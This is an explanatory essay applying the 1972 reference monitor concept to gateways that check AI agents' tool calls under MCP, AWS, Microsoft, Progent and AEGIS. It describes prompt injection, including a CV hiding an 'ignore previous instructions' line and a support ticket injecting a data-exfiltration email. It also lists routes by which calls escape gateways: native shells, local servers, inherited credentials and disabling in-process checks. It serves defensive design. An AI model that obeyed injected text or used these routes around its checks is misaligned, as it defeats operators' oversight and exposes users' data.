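# The reference monitor and complete mediation applied to AI agent tool gateways

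## The 1972 reference monitor and today's agent tool gateways

In computer security, the reference monitor concept requires that every access by a subject (an active party, such as a user or a running program) to an object (a file, a device, another program) pass a check against a list of authorized accesses. James P. Anderson, a consultant, described the idea in a 1972 report to the US Air Force and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, so that no access goes around it, and verifiable, which for Anderson meant small enough that analysts could establish that it works.

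The idea is now being applied to AI agents, which are software in which a language model selects the actions. An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its arguments and that other software executes. A tool gateway intercepts each call and allows, denies, changes or holds it before it takes effect. Vendors offer gateways as the point of control over agents, and several research papers describe their own gateways as reference monitors. That is a strong claim, since none of the commercial operating systems of 1972 met Anderson's requirements when he applied them.

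### The user who is already inside

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It mostly avoided the difficulty by clearing everyone who used a machine for the most secret data on it, then using locks, procedures and encrypted lines to keep outsiders out. The problem was partly financial. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports the work of a panel of specialists, estimated that a better solution could save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running the computers that handled classified data.

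Securing the perimeter no longer helps once cleared and uncleared people share a machine. The panel's central worry was the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account, can write and run programs, and uses them to subvert the operating system that keeps users apart. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson set motive aside because a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence. Commercial systems lacked that defence because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls that caught programming errors but did little against a deliberate attack.

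The defence therefore has to sit in whatever controls the execution of programs. It has to limit each program's references to other programs and data to those an outside authority has granted to the user on whose behalf the program runs. Tying the limit to that user matters a good deal for agents.

Anderson represented such grants with an access matrix, which he credited to Graham and Denning. Each subject has a row and each object a column, and the cell where they meet lists the permitted kinds of access, such as read, write or execute. A subject can also have a column, since one program may have the right to stop another.

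### A concept, a mechanism and three requirements

Anderson distinguished the reference monitor from the reference validation mechanism, though later writers often confuse them. The reference monitor is the concept that every reference by any program to any program, data or device is validated. The reference validation mechanism is the combination of hardware and software that implements the concept. The three requirements apply to the mechanism, because only an implementation can be tampered with or bypassed.

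He explained the need for tamper-proofness only briefly because he thought it obvious. If someone can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand, its checks are meaningless, and no one can certify a system that relies on them.

Verifiability he defended at more length. The mechanism is the security of the system, so somebody has to be able to show that it works correctly in all cases and that nothing escapes it. Hence the demand for a mechanism small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". In the second volume he equated this with being capable of proof. Attacking the system to see what breaks was no substitute. The "tiger teams" that tried to penetrate computers of the period could reveal flaws, but a team that found nothing would have shown only that the state of the system was unknown. (The question was academic: no team known to the panel had yet failed.)

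The requirement that the mechanism always be invoked applies to every program, including the operating system. Anderson added a corollary that designers may suspend checking for some programs, for speed or because those programs need wide access, but the exempted programs then count as part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. Each exemption therefore enlarges what is now called the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. The increase can be roughly measured in lines of code.

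### The test on GCOS III

Anderson tried the requirements on a real machine, the HIS 635 mainframe with its operating system, GCOS III, in use for general programming.

The hardware already had something like a reference monitor. A bounds register held the limits of the running program's memory area, and the processor blocked any direct reference outside them. But a program had to call the GCOS III supervisor to read input or write output. In Anderson's view, the supervisor was an extension of the program's user while it worked on the request, so its references needed checking like any others. Most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state, where the hardware suspended the bounds check, so the mechanism was not always invoked.

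Anderson argued that GCOS III would fail the other requirements even if the whole system were treated as the mechanism. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to assure that an analysis was complete. He also took the success of a number of penetration exercises as sufficient evidence that it was not tamper-proof.

Operating systems ran unchecked because they needed to reach all of memory and the machines of the day offered only two settings, checked and unchecked. According to the second volume, a service routine in most systems also could not determine which program had called it, so it could not limit itself to that program's rights. The panel's preferred remedy was hardware in which small protected entries, called descriptors, fixed what each program, including service routines, could reach. Most of the operating system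 could then run under the same checks as other programs, leaving a much smaller core to verify.

Anderson also listed what the concept assumes but does not provide. It assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times, that physical security protects the machine, its terminals and its storage media, that the communication lines are protected, and that the hardware either works properly or tolerates its own faults. He expected existing technology to satisfy most of these conditions. Even a mechanism that met all three requirements would enforce the wrong person's rights if authentication had failed.

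Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the principle of complete mediation its usual wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This is close to Anderson's "always invoked" but goes further. It covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a system may not be running its ordinary checks. It also implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, which Anderson had treated as a precondition. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of remembering the result of an earlier check to save time. Like Anderson, they recognized that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. They also gave another reason to keep the mechanism small. An error that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in ordinary use, because ordinary users never try the path. Finding it requires reading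 the design line by line, which is feasible only if the design is small.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text, so developers surround it with a program called a harness, which builds the model's input and executes its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a reply without a tool call.

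In Bolin's example, the model's output names a tool called "shell" and gives its arguments, which are a command that prints a project's README file and the directory in which to run it. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the next prompt. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a slightly longer task, fixing some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The harness, rather than the model, opens the files. It acts on text the model produced, so a check can be placed between that text and the action.

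The available tools run in different places. The Codex tool list that Bolin prints contains a shell and a planning tool that belong to the harness, a web search provided by OpenAI's programming interface, and a weather forecast from a server that the user has configured. The model receives all four in one list. Tools built into the harness are called native tools. The weather forecast comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. Codex confines its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment with restricted file and network access, but it does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, which must provide their own guardrails.

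The specification page *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) divides MCP into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, and it contains the harness. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. A server offers tools and may be a process on the same machine or a service on the internet. Under the stated design principles, servers should be extremely easy to build, and the harder duties fall to the host. It enforces security policy, obtains the user's consent and keeps servers from seeing into one another. The project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, so a great many hosts now have those duties.

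### Prompt injection

The harness feeds every tool result back into the prompt, so text written by strangers reaches the model through the same channel as the user's instructions. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text in the data the agent reads as an instruction. The Record gives an example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The system may follow the hidden instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV.

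The cause is that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions. In the agency's words, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, "there is only ever 'next token'", the next fragment of text to predict. In SQL injection, a related attack, a database executes data as a command, and developers can prevent this by making the database keep the two apart. The agency thinks prompt injection may never be fixed so completely. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that training models to favour genuine instructions, or marking data as data, adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. The agency prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the older literature, a confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its authority for their own ends. The GCOS III service routine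 that could not tell who had called it was open to much the same abuse.

### Where the gateway sits

MCP itself does little to stop an injected instruction from becoming an action. The server sends descriptions of its tools, the model produces a call, the client forwards it and the server executes it. Microsoft, in an April 2026 post about its own product, notes that the protocol has no built-in point for deciding whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this time. The US National Security Agency also judged, in its May 2026 guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that the specification at the time was not secure enough.

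Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit fills the gap with a layer between the MCP client and the servers. It checks each call against written rules, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. To argue for such a layer, Microsoft ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent whose only protection was safety instructions in its prompt, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent. The exact figure deserves little weight because the test was small and in-house, and Microsoft had a toolkit to promote. The conclusion that instructions to a model are not a security boundary agrees with the NCSC's reasoning, which does not depend on the figure.

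A gateway can also sit inside the harness or on the network. Anthropic lets developers attach hooks to the harness, which run the developers' own code to intercept, modify or block a call before it runs. These hooks apply to native tools as well as to those reached through Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company can also place a gateway on the network in front of remote servers. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this easier by requiring the header of each web request to include the method and the tool's name, so a gateway can read them without opening the body.

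Anderson's terms apply fairly well to this arrangement. The subject is the agent, acting on behalf of a user, and the objects are the files, mailboxes and database records that the tools reach. The gateway corresponds to the reference validation mechanism, its written policy to the access matrix, and whoever writes the policy to the outside authority.

The 1972 threat model only partly fits an agent tool gateway. In 1972, the malicious user wrote the hostile program himself. An agent's user may be honest while the hostile instructions come from a web page. The resulting tool call still carries the user's authority, so a check of the user's rights will allow it if the user had the right to make that call.

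The other difference is that the bounds register checked actual memory references as the processor made them, whereas a gateway checks a description of an action that other software is about to perform. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at a lower level, argues that monitors at the point of tool dispatch cover only the actions an agent declares. *Tether* (2026) adds that existing agent monitors assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, an assumption that fits calls to a weather forecast tool better than shell commands.

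### The model as the untrusted program

Nearly all of these designs treat the model itself as untrusted, even though its maker has usually trained it to behave. *APPA* (2026), a design that restricts where an agent's data may flow, gives the reasons in its threat model. The model is "strictly policy-untrusted" because prompt injection, hallucination or poor reasoning could each lead it to propose any tool call. Only prompt injection involves an attacker, but the monitor does not need to determine which cause is at work, just as Anderson's panel did not need to distinguish a spy from an employee with a grievance. In *APPA*, the model's output can affect how well a task goes but cannot create an authorization.

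*Agenra* (2026) takes the assumption to its limit, aiming to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. In *KAIJU* (2026), the gate compares each call with, among other things, a declared intent for the task. That declaration has to come from a deployment setting or an authenticated caller, because if the model could supply it, the model would in effect be approving its own actions.

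A system that distrusts the model has to trust other components instead. In *Agenra*, the application has to supply correct descriptions of the tools and their effects, correct classifications of data sources, and properly issued approvals. The monitor and the dispatch path, which is the code that carries a call to the check and then to the tool, need protection from modification. Much of that path commonly runs through the harness. By Anderson's corollary, a harness that executes some native tools without consulting the gateway is an exempted program, and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. This is true even if the gateway is called the reference monitor, as it was for the bounds register on the HIS 635.

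*Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a gateway called ARM and states that it has all three classical properties of a reference monitor, but these claims depend partly on how ARM is deployed. For complete mediation, the paper relies on ARM being the only MCP proxy between the model's client and the tool server, so that "under the deployment model" no alternative path exists. Adding a native shell to the same agent makes this false, even if ARM itself is unchanged. For tamper-proofness, ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and the agent cannot modify its rules. How far that protects the rules depends on what else the agent's tools can reach on the same machine. For verifiability, the paper offers four deterministic layers that can each be analysed and tested in isolation. Anderson wanted considerably more than this, namely tests that cover the whole mechanism and everything exempted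 from it, and whose completeness somebody could assure.

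## How a gateway decides a single tool call

For example, an online shop gives its customer-support agent three tools and later adds a shell. The shop's policy caps refunds at $50 and lets the agent email only the person who wrote the ticket.

| Tool | Arguments | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | ticket number | allow |
| issue_refund | ticket number, amount | allow if the amount is at most $50 |
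| send_email | ticket number, recipient, text | allow if the recipient is the ticket's author |
| run_shell (added later) | command | no rule yet |

In ticket 4417, a customer reports that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The ticket also contains an injected instruction to email the shop's internal notes to an outside address. The model reads the ticket and proposes two calls, a $40 refund on that ticket and an email to the outside address. The gateway should allow the refund and deny the email.

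### From the model's output to the refund

Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents most of this path for the gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its hosted service for running agents. The gateway gives the agent one network address for its tools, so the harness sends the refund call there instead of to the refund service. The message contains the tool's name and the arguments the model produced. The harness sends a signed token from the company's identity system with the message, and the gateway validates this token first.

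The gateway then turns the message into an authorization request. In AWS's *Policy Overview*, the request has a principal (whoever the token identifies), an action (the tool's name), a resource (the gateway itself) and a context that holds the arguments. Anderson's access matrix would have a column for each customer account, but here the account is only an argument, so the policy protects it only if a rule checks that argument.

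How well a gateway can identify the user depends on what the token or session record contains. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification from the team behind the Agent Governance Toolkit, requires each session record to name the agent but makes the user's name optional. A gateway can therefore conform to the specification without identifying the user the agent is acting for, although Anderson tied a program's limits to the user it runs for.

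AgentCore evaluates the request against policies in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS in which each rule permits or forbids something. If any forbid rule matches, the engine denies the call. Otherwise, it allows the call only if at least one permit rule matches. The $40 refund matches the shop's permit rule. The email matches none, so the gateway denies it even though no forbid rule lists the outside address.

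The engine applies the rule as written, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule requires the amount to be below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail.

Microsoft's interface is coarser. The gateway checks the tool's name against a deny list and then an allow list, asks for approval if the name is on a list of sensitive tools, and finally checks a rate limit. A separate policy engine can supply these lists, but they contain only names. To cap refunds at $50 through this interface, the shop would have to mark issue_refund as sensitive and write an approval function that reads the amount. An empty allow list permits every tool that the deny list does not name, whereas Cedar without policies permits nothing. If the shop had left its allow list empty, run_shell would work as soon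 as it was added.

Once the gateway allows a call, the call needs a credential that the refund service will accept. A post on AWS's security blog describes a set-up in which a function attached to the gateway fetches a service account's password and adds it to the request. The model doesn't need to hold the password, which helps prevent calls that bypass the gateway. But the refund service receives the same account's credentials whichever user is behind the request, so the gateway is the last place where a decision can take the user into account.

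The gateway forwards the call, the service issues the refund, and the reply comes back through the gateway. Microsoft requires every reply to be scanned for injected instructions, leaked credentials, personal data and URLs that appear to carry data out. The operator can block a flagged reply, redact it, or log it and let it through. Blocking is the default, and email addresses count as personal data, so the support agent could not read a ticket containing its author's address. Redaction would remove the address, which the agent needs for its answer. Logging alone would also let injected instructions through. The shop would probably have to write its own scanner.

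For each decision on a call, the gateway also records the time, agent, tool, arguments, verdict and reason. It records the scan of the reply separately. The denied email produces no reply to scan, and the harness receives the reason for the refusal, which it can pass to the model.

### When the check itself fails

A gateway fails closed if it denies the action whenever it cannot complete the check, for example because the policy engine is unreachable or a scanner has crashed. Microsoft requires all components to fail closed and lists how each should behave on failure, but two entries fit the rule poorly. The component that consults the public database of software vulnerabilities logs an error and returns an empty list if the database is unreachable, which looks the same as a clean result. The detector that compares tool definitions with a stored baseline is meant to respond to a failure by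 setting a baseline and reporting no change. Neither component decides a call directly, but an operator could be reassured by a check that did not happen.

Failing closed reduces availability. For example, an AgentCore gateway needs three permissions in AWS's access system before it can query the policy engine. Without them, it denies every tool call, including calls that a policy permits, according to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*. AWS's command-line tool omits these permissions when it creates a gateway, so the administrator has to add them by hand. Operators can test the setup first in a log-only mode, in which the engine records decisions without enforcing them. In that mode, however, a lack of one of the permissions causes only silent failures, and the problem becomes visible when operators switch to enforcement.

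A failure in the middle of a task also leaves the work half done. If the engine goes down after the refund, the customer has the money but no explanation.

Failing closed protects much less once the tool has run. The gateway inspects the refund service's reply only after the refund has gone out. If it blocks the reply, the model gets no confirmation and may request the refund again. The $50 rule would allow the second $40 refund too.

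### Decisions that depend on earlier calls

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give a formal version of the decision that deals with such repetition. Let s be the current state, meaning everything about the environment that matters to the policy, and let t be the proposed tool call. A function Δ predicts the state that would follow:

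s′ = Δ(s, t)

The policy Π maps a state to Allow or Block. The monitor intercepts the tool call t, computes the state s′ that the call would produce, and evaluates Π(s′). If the result is Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. If it is Block, the monitor discards s′, keeps the current state s, and returns an explanation to the agent.

If the shop meant $50 per ticket rather than per call, the state has to include the total refunded on each ticket, and Π accepts only states in which no total exceeds $50.

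- The first call refunds $40 on ticket 4417. The total would rise from $0 to $40, so the monitor allows the call and commits the new state.
- The second call is identical. The total would rise to $80, so the monitor blocks the call and the total stays at $40.

Either call would pass if it came first. A stateless check of the amount would allow both, along with any number of further $40 refunds.

The email rule needs state too, because a call to send_email does not show who wrote the ticket. The gateway must either look up the author or remember what read_ticket returned. Standard Cedar policies depend only on the current request, so AWS added temporal policies, written in a compatible language named Dogwood. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a bank transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup in the same session returned. The shop could likewise require the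 ticket number and the recipient to match the same earlier reply from read_ticket. If the rule checked only the recipient, an agent that had read two customers' tickets could send one customer the details of the other's ticket.

A gateway can also use state to deny a tool because of what the agent has read. In an example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a healthcare agent can send external notifications until it opens a patient's chart. After that, the gateway denies them for the rest of the session.

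These rules depend on the history available to them. AWS's *Temporal policies* limits that history to one session and each rule's window to 24 hours. The caller supplies the session identifier, so a caller can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS therefore warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller. A prompt injection can exploit this only if it can influence the identifier, which is a good reason for the harness to set it. Even then, a $50 limit over the life of a ticket needs a total that persists across sessions, most naturally in the refund service.

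The formal model also assumes that Δ predicts correctly. If the refund service rejects a call that the gateway allowed, the predicted total is too high. AWS keeps separate records of authorized requests and successful replies, and its example spending limit adds up the requests. A failed transfer therefore still uses up part of the budget, and the gateway may refuse a later transfer that is actually within the limit.

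Some policies depend on facts that the gateway can only estimate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider a request that draws on two earlier messages, to which a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential information. A monitor that compared each message with a threshold of 0.5 would treat both as harmless, but the probability that at least one is confidential is about 0.59 if the two are independent and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. Their method computes an upper bound on this probability that holds under any correlation and compares that bound with the threshold. It assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the classifier errs, which is a strong assumption when an attacker may have written the text being classified.

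### Writing rules for each task

The shop can write its rules by hand because its agent has one job. A general assistant gets a different task each time, and a policy broad enough for all of them would permit many attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write a policy for each task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Forbid rules take precedence, and a call that matches no rule fails. The model takes no part in checking calls against the rules.

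In one example, a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model then proposes adding those tools to the policy. Once the assistant has looked up the user's Slack name, another update restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the gateway blocks the call.

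The model that updates the policy may also read the hostile email, so Progent compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows no new calls and applies immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, whatever the model has read. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

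For the support agent, Progent could apply the email rule by narrowing the permitted recipient after the agent reads the ticket. The limit on total refunds is harder to enforce because Progent's conditions cover only the current call's arguments. The model could lower the cap to $10 after a $40 refund, but nothing forces it to.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with injected instructions in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the current version of Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as without Progent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was both the agent and the policy writer. Some later models resist more of these attacks unaided. With Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate on AgentDojo was 6.8 percent without Progent and 0.5 percent with it.

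The main tests automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. This tested the policies under demanding conditions, but it also meant that monotonic confinement did not contribute to the results. The results are mostly due to the first policy, which the model writes before it sees any untrusted text. That policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. Human review of the first policy and all expansions reduced it to zero, although the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload would be modest.

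*Progent* does not try to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another because, they said, even a person could not tell the difference. A customer who lies about a broken kettle to get a $40 refund would also succeed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of Progent, adds that the guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen those policies. Comparing the old and new policies addresses the second problem only if someone closely reviews any expanded permissions.

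When Progent refuses a call, by default it tells the agent why and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This helps an honest agent finish its task, but it is riskier advice for an agent that has run_shell.

### What 48 blocked attacks can show

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) puts more weight on what the arguments contain. Its hook patches the software libraries that agents use to call language models, so the agent's own code stays the same. When a model's reply contains a tool call, the hook suspends execution and sends the call to a separate decision service. The service extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks and access to password files. It then applies written policies. Calls that break a policy fail, and high-risk calls keep the agent paused for up to five minutes, pending a human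 decision.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers compiled. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, or 1.2 percent. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local deployment, which is negligible compared with the second or more that a model typically takes to respond. A remote decision service would add network time, but the delay would probably still be negligible.

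The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, the standard statistical bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use for detectors would allow a miss rate of up to about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence. The sample was not random, because the developers took the attacks from documented techniques, which are also what the patterns look for. The suite also contains only two cases of data exfiltration. The test shows that the patterns work on familiar attacks but gives little indication of how they would perform against someone who had studied them. The developers acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. Anderson made a similar point about penetration teams that find nothing.

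The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the agent's job. All six errors were legitimate database queries that contained an OR condition. An agent that writes many such queries could trigger false positives far more often than 1.2 percent of the time, while the support agent, which writes none, might never trigger one. The patterns can't catch a $5,000 refund, because the scan covers only text and the amount is a number, so stopping the refund would require a rule on the amount.

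### A hook, a proxy or a cloud service

A hook inside the harness covers native tools and has direct access to the harness's information about the task, but it depends on the software around it. Yuan and colleagues treat both the hook and the decision service as trusted components, and they exclude from their threat model any call made outside the patched client.

A separate MCP proxy, such as the one Microsoft specifies, can work with an agent whose code the operator cannot change. Shi and colleagues offer Progent as either a proxy or a library. They report that the proxy requires only a change of network addresses, but cannot protect built-in tools that bypass MCP. The library can cover those tools, but requires adding a few lines of code to the agent.

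AgentCore moves the proxy into AWS's infrastructure, where AWS also runs the policy engine. A company can apply the same rules to agents built with different frameworks. The service also preserves the original caller's identity when a request passes from the gateway to an agent and back. Temporal policies are limited because a session cannot cross AWS accounts or regions, and because any outside component in the chain needs custom code to forward the identity token.

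AWS describes the enforcement as reliable however the agent is implemented. This is fair for calls that reach the gateway, and AWS elsewhere limits the claim to traffic routed through it. If the shop adds run_shell as a native tool, the harness would never send run_shell calls to the gateway, so Cedar's default deny would not apply to them.

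## Tool calls that never reach the gateway

The shop's shell is only the most obvious exception to Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. Current agents have at least seven routes from the model's output to an effect, and whether a gateway receives a call depends on the route. The table compares a network gateway in front of MCP servers with a hook inside the harness.

| Route | Does the call reach a network gateway? | Does it reach a hook in the harness? |
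|---|---|---|
| Remote MCP server | Yes, if the client uses the gateway's address | Yes |
| Local MCP server | No | Yes |
| Native tool | No | Yes |
| Tool on the model provider's servers | No | No, only the result does |
| Function inside an agent framework | No | Only if the framework runs the hook |
| Connection from one server to another | Only if that connection also uses the gateway | No |
| Direct API call with a credential from the environment | No | Only the command that starts it |

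### Seven routes to an effect

Gateways fit remote MCP servers best. The client sends each call over the web, and if its configuration lists the gateway's address instead of the server's, the gateway receives the call. MCP does not require that configuration. If someone at the shop adds a second server under its own address, the model gets both servers' tools in one list, and calls to the second server bypass the gateway. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, includes such "shadow" servers in its top ten risks for MCP. In April 2026, Microsoft rated its own toolkit's coverage of them as partial, and controls for discovering unregistered servers were still on its roadmap.

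Local servers need no network connection to the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output, one message per line. If a developer gives the support agent a local server for the shop's order database, a network gateway would receive none of the calls, though other network equipment might record the server's connection to the database. An operator can add a gateway by having the client launch a proxy, which launches the real server and relays the lines. The messages have no headers, so the proxy has to parse each one to find the tool's name. The parsing is easy enough, but somebody has to set up the proxy for every local server on every machine, usually in a configuration file that the machine's user can edit.

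Of the two checks, only the hook applies to native tools. It is much less clear what approving a shell command will allow than what approving a $40 refund will allow, but the hook at least receives the call and can check it.

Even a hook cannot stop a tool that runs on the model provider's servers, such as the web search in Codex's tool list. The harness includes the search tool in its request, OpenAI's servers run a search when the model calls the tool, and the harness receives the results after the query has already gone out. The shop can leave the tool off the list, but it cannot allow or block individual searches unless the provider offers a setting for that. The same problem arises if the provider contacts MCP servers from its own machines without going through the shop's gateway.

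Agent frameworks also let developers register an ordinary function in their own program as a tool. When the model names the function, the framework calls it directly, and no message leaves the process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) argues that MCP is the right place for a gateway because every tool call uses the same protocol method, whichever framework it comes from. That is true of tools that developers have moved to MCP, but the framework calls a function in its own process without using that method.

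A single approved call can also lead to several more connections. After the gateway approves issue_refund, the refund server may contact a payment processor, a fraud-checking service and the shop's accounts. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, servers keep their own connections to local and remote resources. The protocol's design principles put interactions between servers under the host's control, but the host can control only what passes through it. By approving the first call, the gateway in effect approves whatever the server does in response.

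The last route needs no tool for the service. An agent that can run code can call the service's programming interface directly if it has the address and, usually, a credential. The code may already have access to that credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that local servers using standard streams retrieve credentials from the environment, which includes the named values a program receives when it starts. Programs normally pass these values on to the programs they launch. If the harness has the order database's password in its environment so that the local server can use it, a shell launched by the same harness may inherit the password too. A hook would receive the shell command but not the request the command sends.

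How much each route matters depends on how companies deploy their servers, and download counts do not measure that. The Model Context Protocol project reported in July 2026 that its TypeScript and Python software kits had each passed a billion total downloads, but developers can use either kit for a local or remote server, with or without a gateway. Son describes both kinds of server as current practice but gives no proportions.

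### Resources, elicitation and sampling

MCP carries more than tool calls, so a gateway that inspects only those calls will miss other traffic, even on a connection it fully controls.

Resources are files, database schemas and other data that a server offers as context for the model. The client reads them with a separate method, and the host application decides which to include and may include them without a request from the model. If the shop's server offered tickets as resources as well as through read_ticket, a rule on read_ticket would not cover them. Rules that depend on earlier calls would also miss them. For example, AWS's rule for the healthcare agent might not trigger if the patient's chart arrived as a resource.

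A gateway can close this gap by also checking the method for reading resources, but one kind of resource need not pass through an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) lets a client fetch a resource directly from the web if its address begins with "https://". Servers are supposed to offer such addresses only when the client can load them on its own. When the client fetches from an address the server chose, a gateway between the two receives only the message containing the address.

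Elicitation lets a server ask the user for more information in the middle of a call. In form mode, the server replies with a question, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. Both messages pass through the gateway, but under the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the answer arrives in a separate field rather than among the tool's arguments. If the refund server asked for the amount on a form, the shop's $50 rule would have no amount to check in the arguments.

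URL mode sends the user to a web page to enter a password, authorize another service or make a payment. Barbettini and Dawson, who proposed it, say these interactions "bypass the MCP client". They had good reason to bypass it, because secrets entered on the page stay out of the model's prompt and the client's logs. The client has to show the user the destination and get their consent first, so the model cannot complete the step alone unless it controls the user's browser.

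In Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server stores the credentials it obtained this way and uses them for later calls. Suppose a support manager grants the refund server's request for access to the shop's accounting service. The next issue_refund call has the same name and arguments as before, but the server can now do more in response. The gateway cannot determine from the call what authority the server has acquired.

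Some of the July changes help with mediation. According to the release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), servers can now ask the client for something only while processing a request from that client, which earlier versions only recommended. Every question to the user therefore traces back to a request that a gateway could have checked. The same revision adds an extension called MCP Apps, which lets servers supply small interactive pages that the host displays. According to the announcement, an action triggered by a button on such a page goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. A hook that runs only on the model's output would still miss the action, because the model did not produce the call.

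Another extension, Tasks, lets a server answer a tool call with a handle for long-running work. The client then uses other methods to check on the work, supply further input or cancel it. A gateway that checked only the original tool call would miss any later input.

Sampling, by contrast, is moving out of the gateway's reach. It lets a server ask the client to run a language model on the server's behalf. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as a way for the client to keep control over which model runs and with what permissions, while the server needs no key of its own. The July revision deprecated the feature. It still works, and the maintainers cannot remove it before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. But the migration path in Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) is for servers to call model providers directly, so a request that could pass through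 the gateway becomes a private connection between the server and a provider. The immediate loss of control is small, because the text a model returns changes nothing by itself, but the shop might still want to know which company's model is reading its customers' tickets.

### Checks inside the agent's own process

A hook in the harness covers more of the seven routes than a network gateway does, but it shares a process with the code it is supposed to control. All code in an ordinary process has the same rights over memory. As Son points out, code in the agent's process can therefore skip the call to a safety library, replace its function, or change the library's verdict before anything acts on it. These bypasses work even if the library has no flaws.

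Operating systems researchers met the same problem with system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data. On UNIX systems, programs usually make these requests through wrapper functions in a standard library. Some early projects added their checks by linking programs to a modified version of this library, which was efficient and easy to implement. But in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, Jain and Sekar explain that a program could skip the wrapper and call the kernel directly, and they conclude that library wrappers were unsuitable for confining untrusted programs.

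Jain and Sekar's alternative also ran outside the kernel, but in a separate process. The kernel stopped the monitored program at each system call and activated the monitor, which could examine or change the request before the kernel carried it out, and inspect the result afterward. A program could still avoid the library, but it could not open a file without making a system call, which triggered the check. Switching between processes slowed programs down. On a 350 MHz Pentium II, the tar archiving program took 5 percent longer under light load, and a web server took 35 percent longer under heavy load.

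Tool calls have no equivalent of that design's kernel. MCP is a convention, and neither the processor nor the operating system requires a program to use it before acting. This is why the other routes in the table are available.

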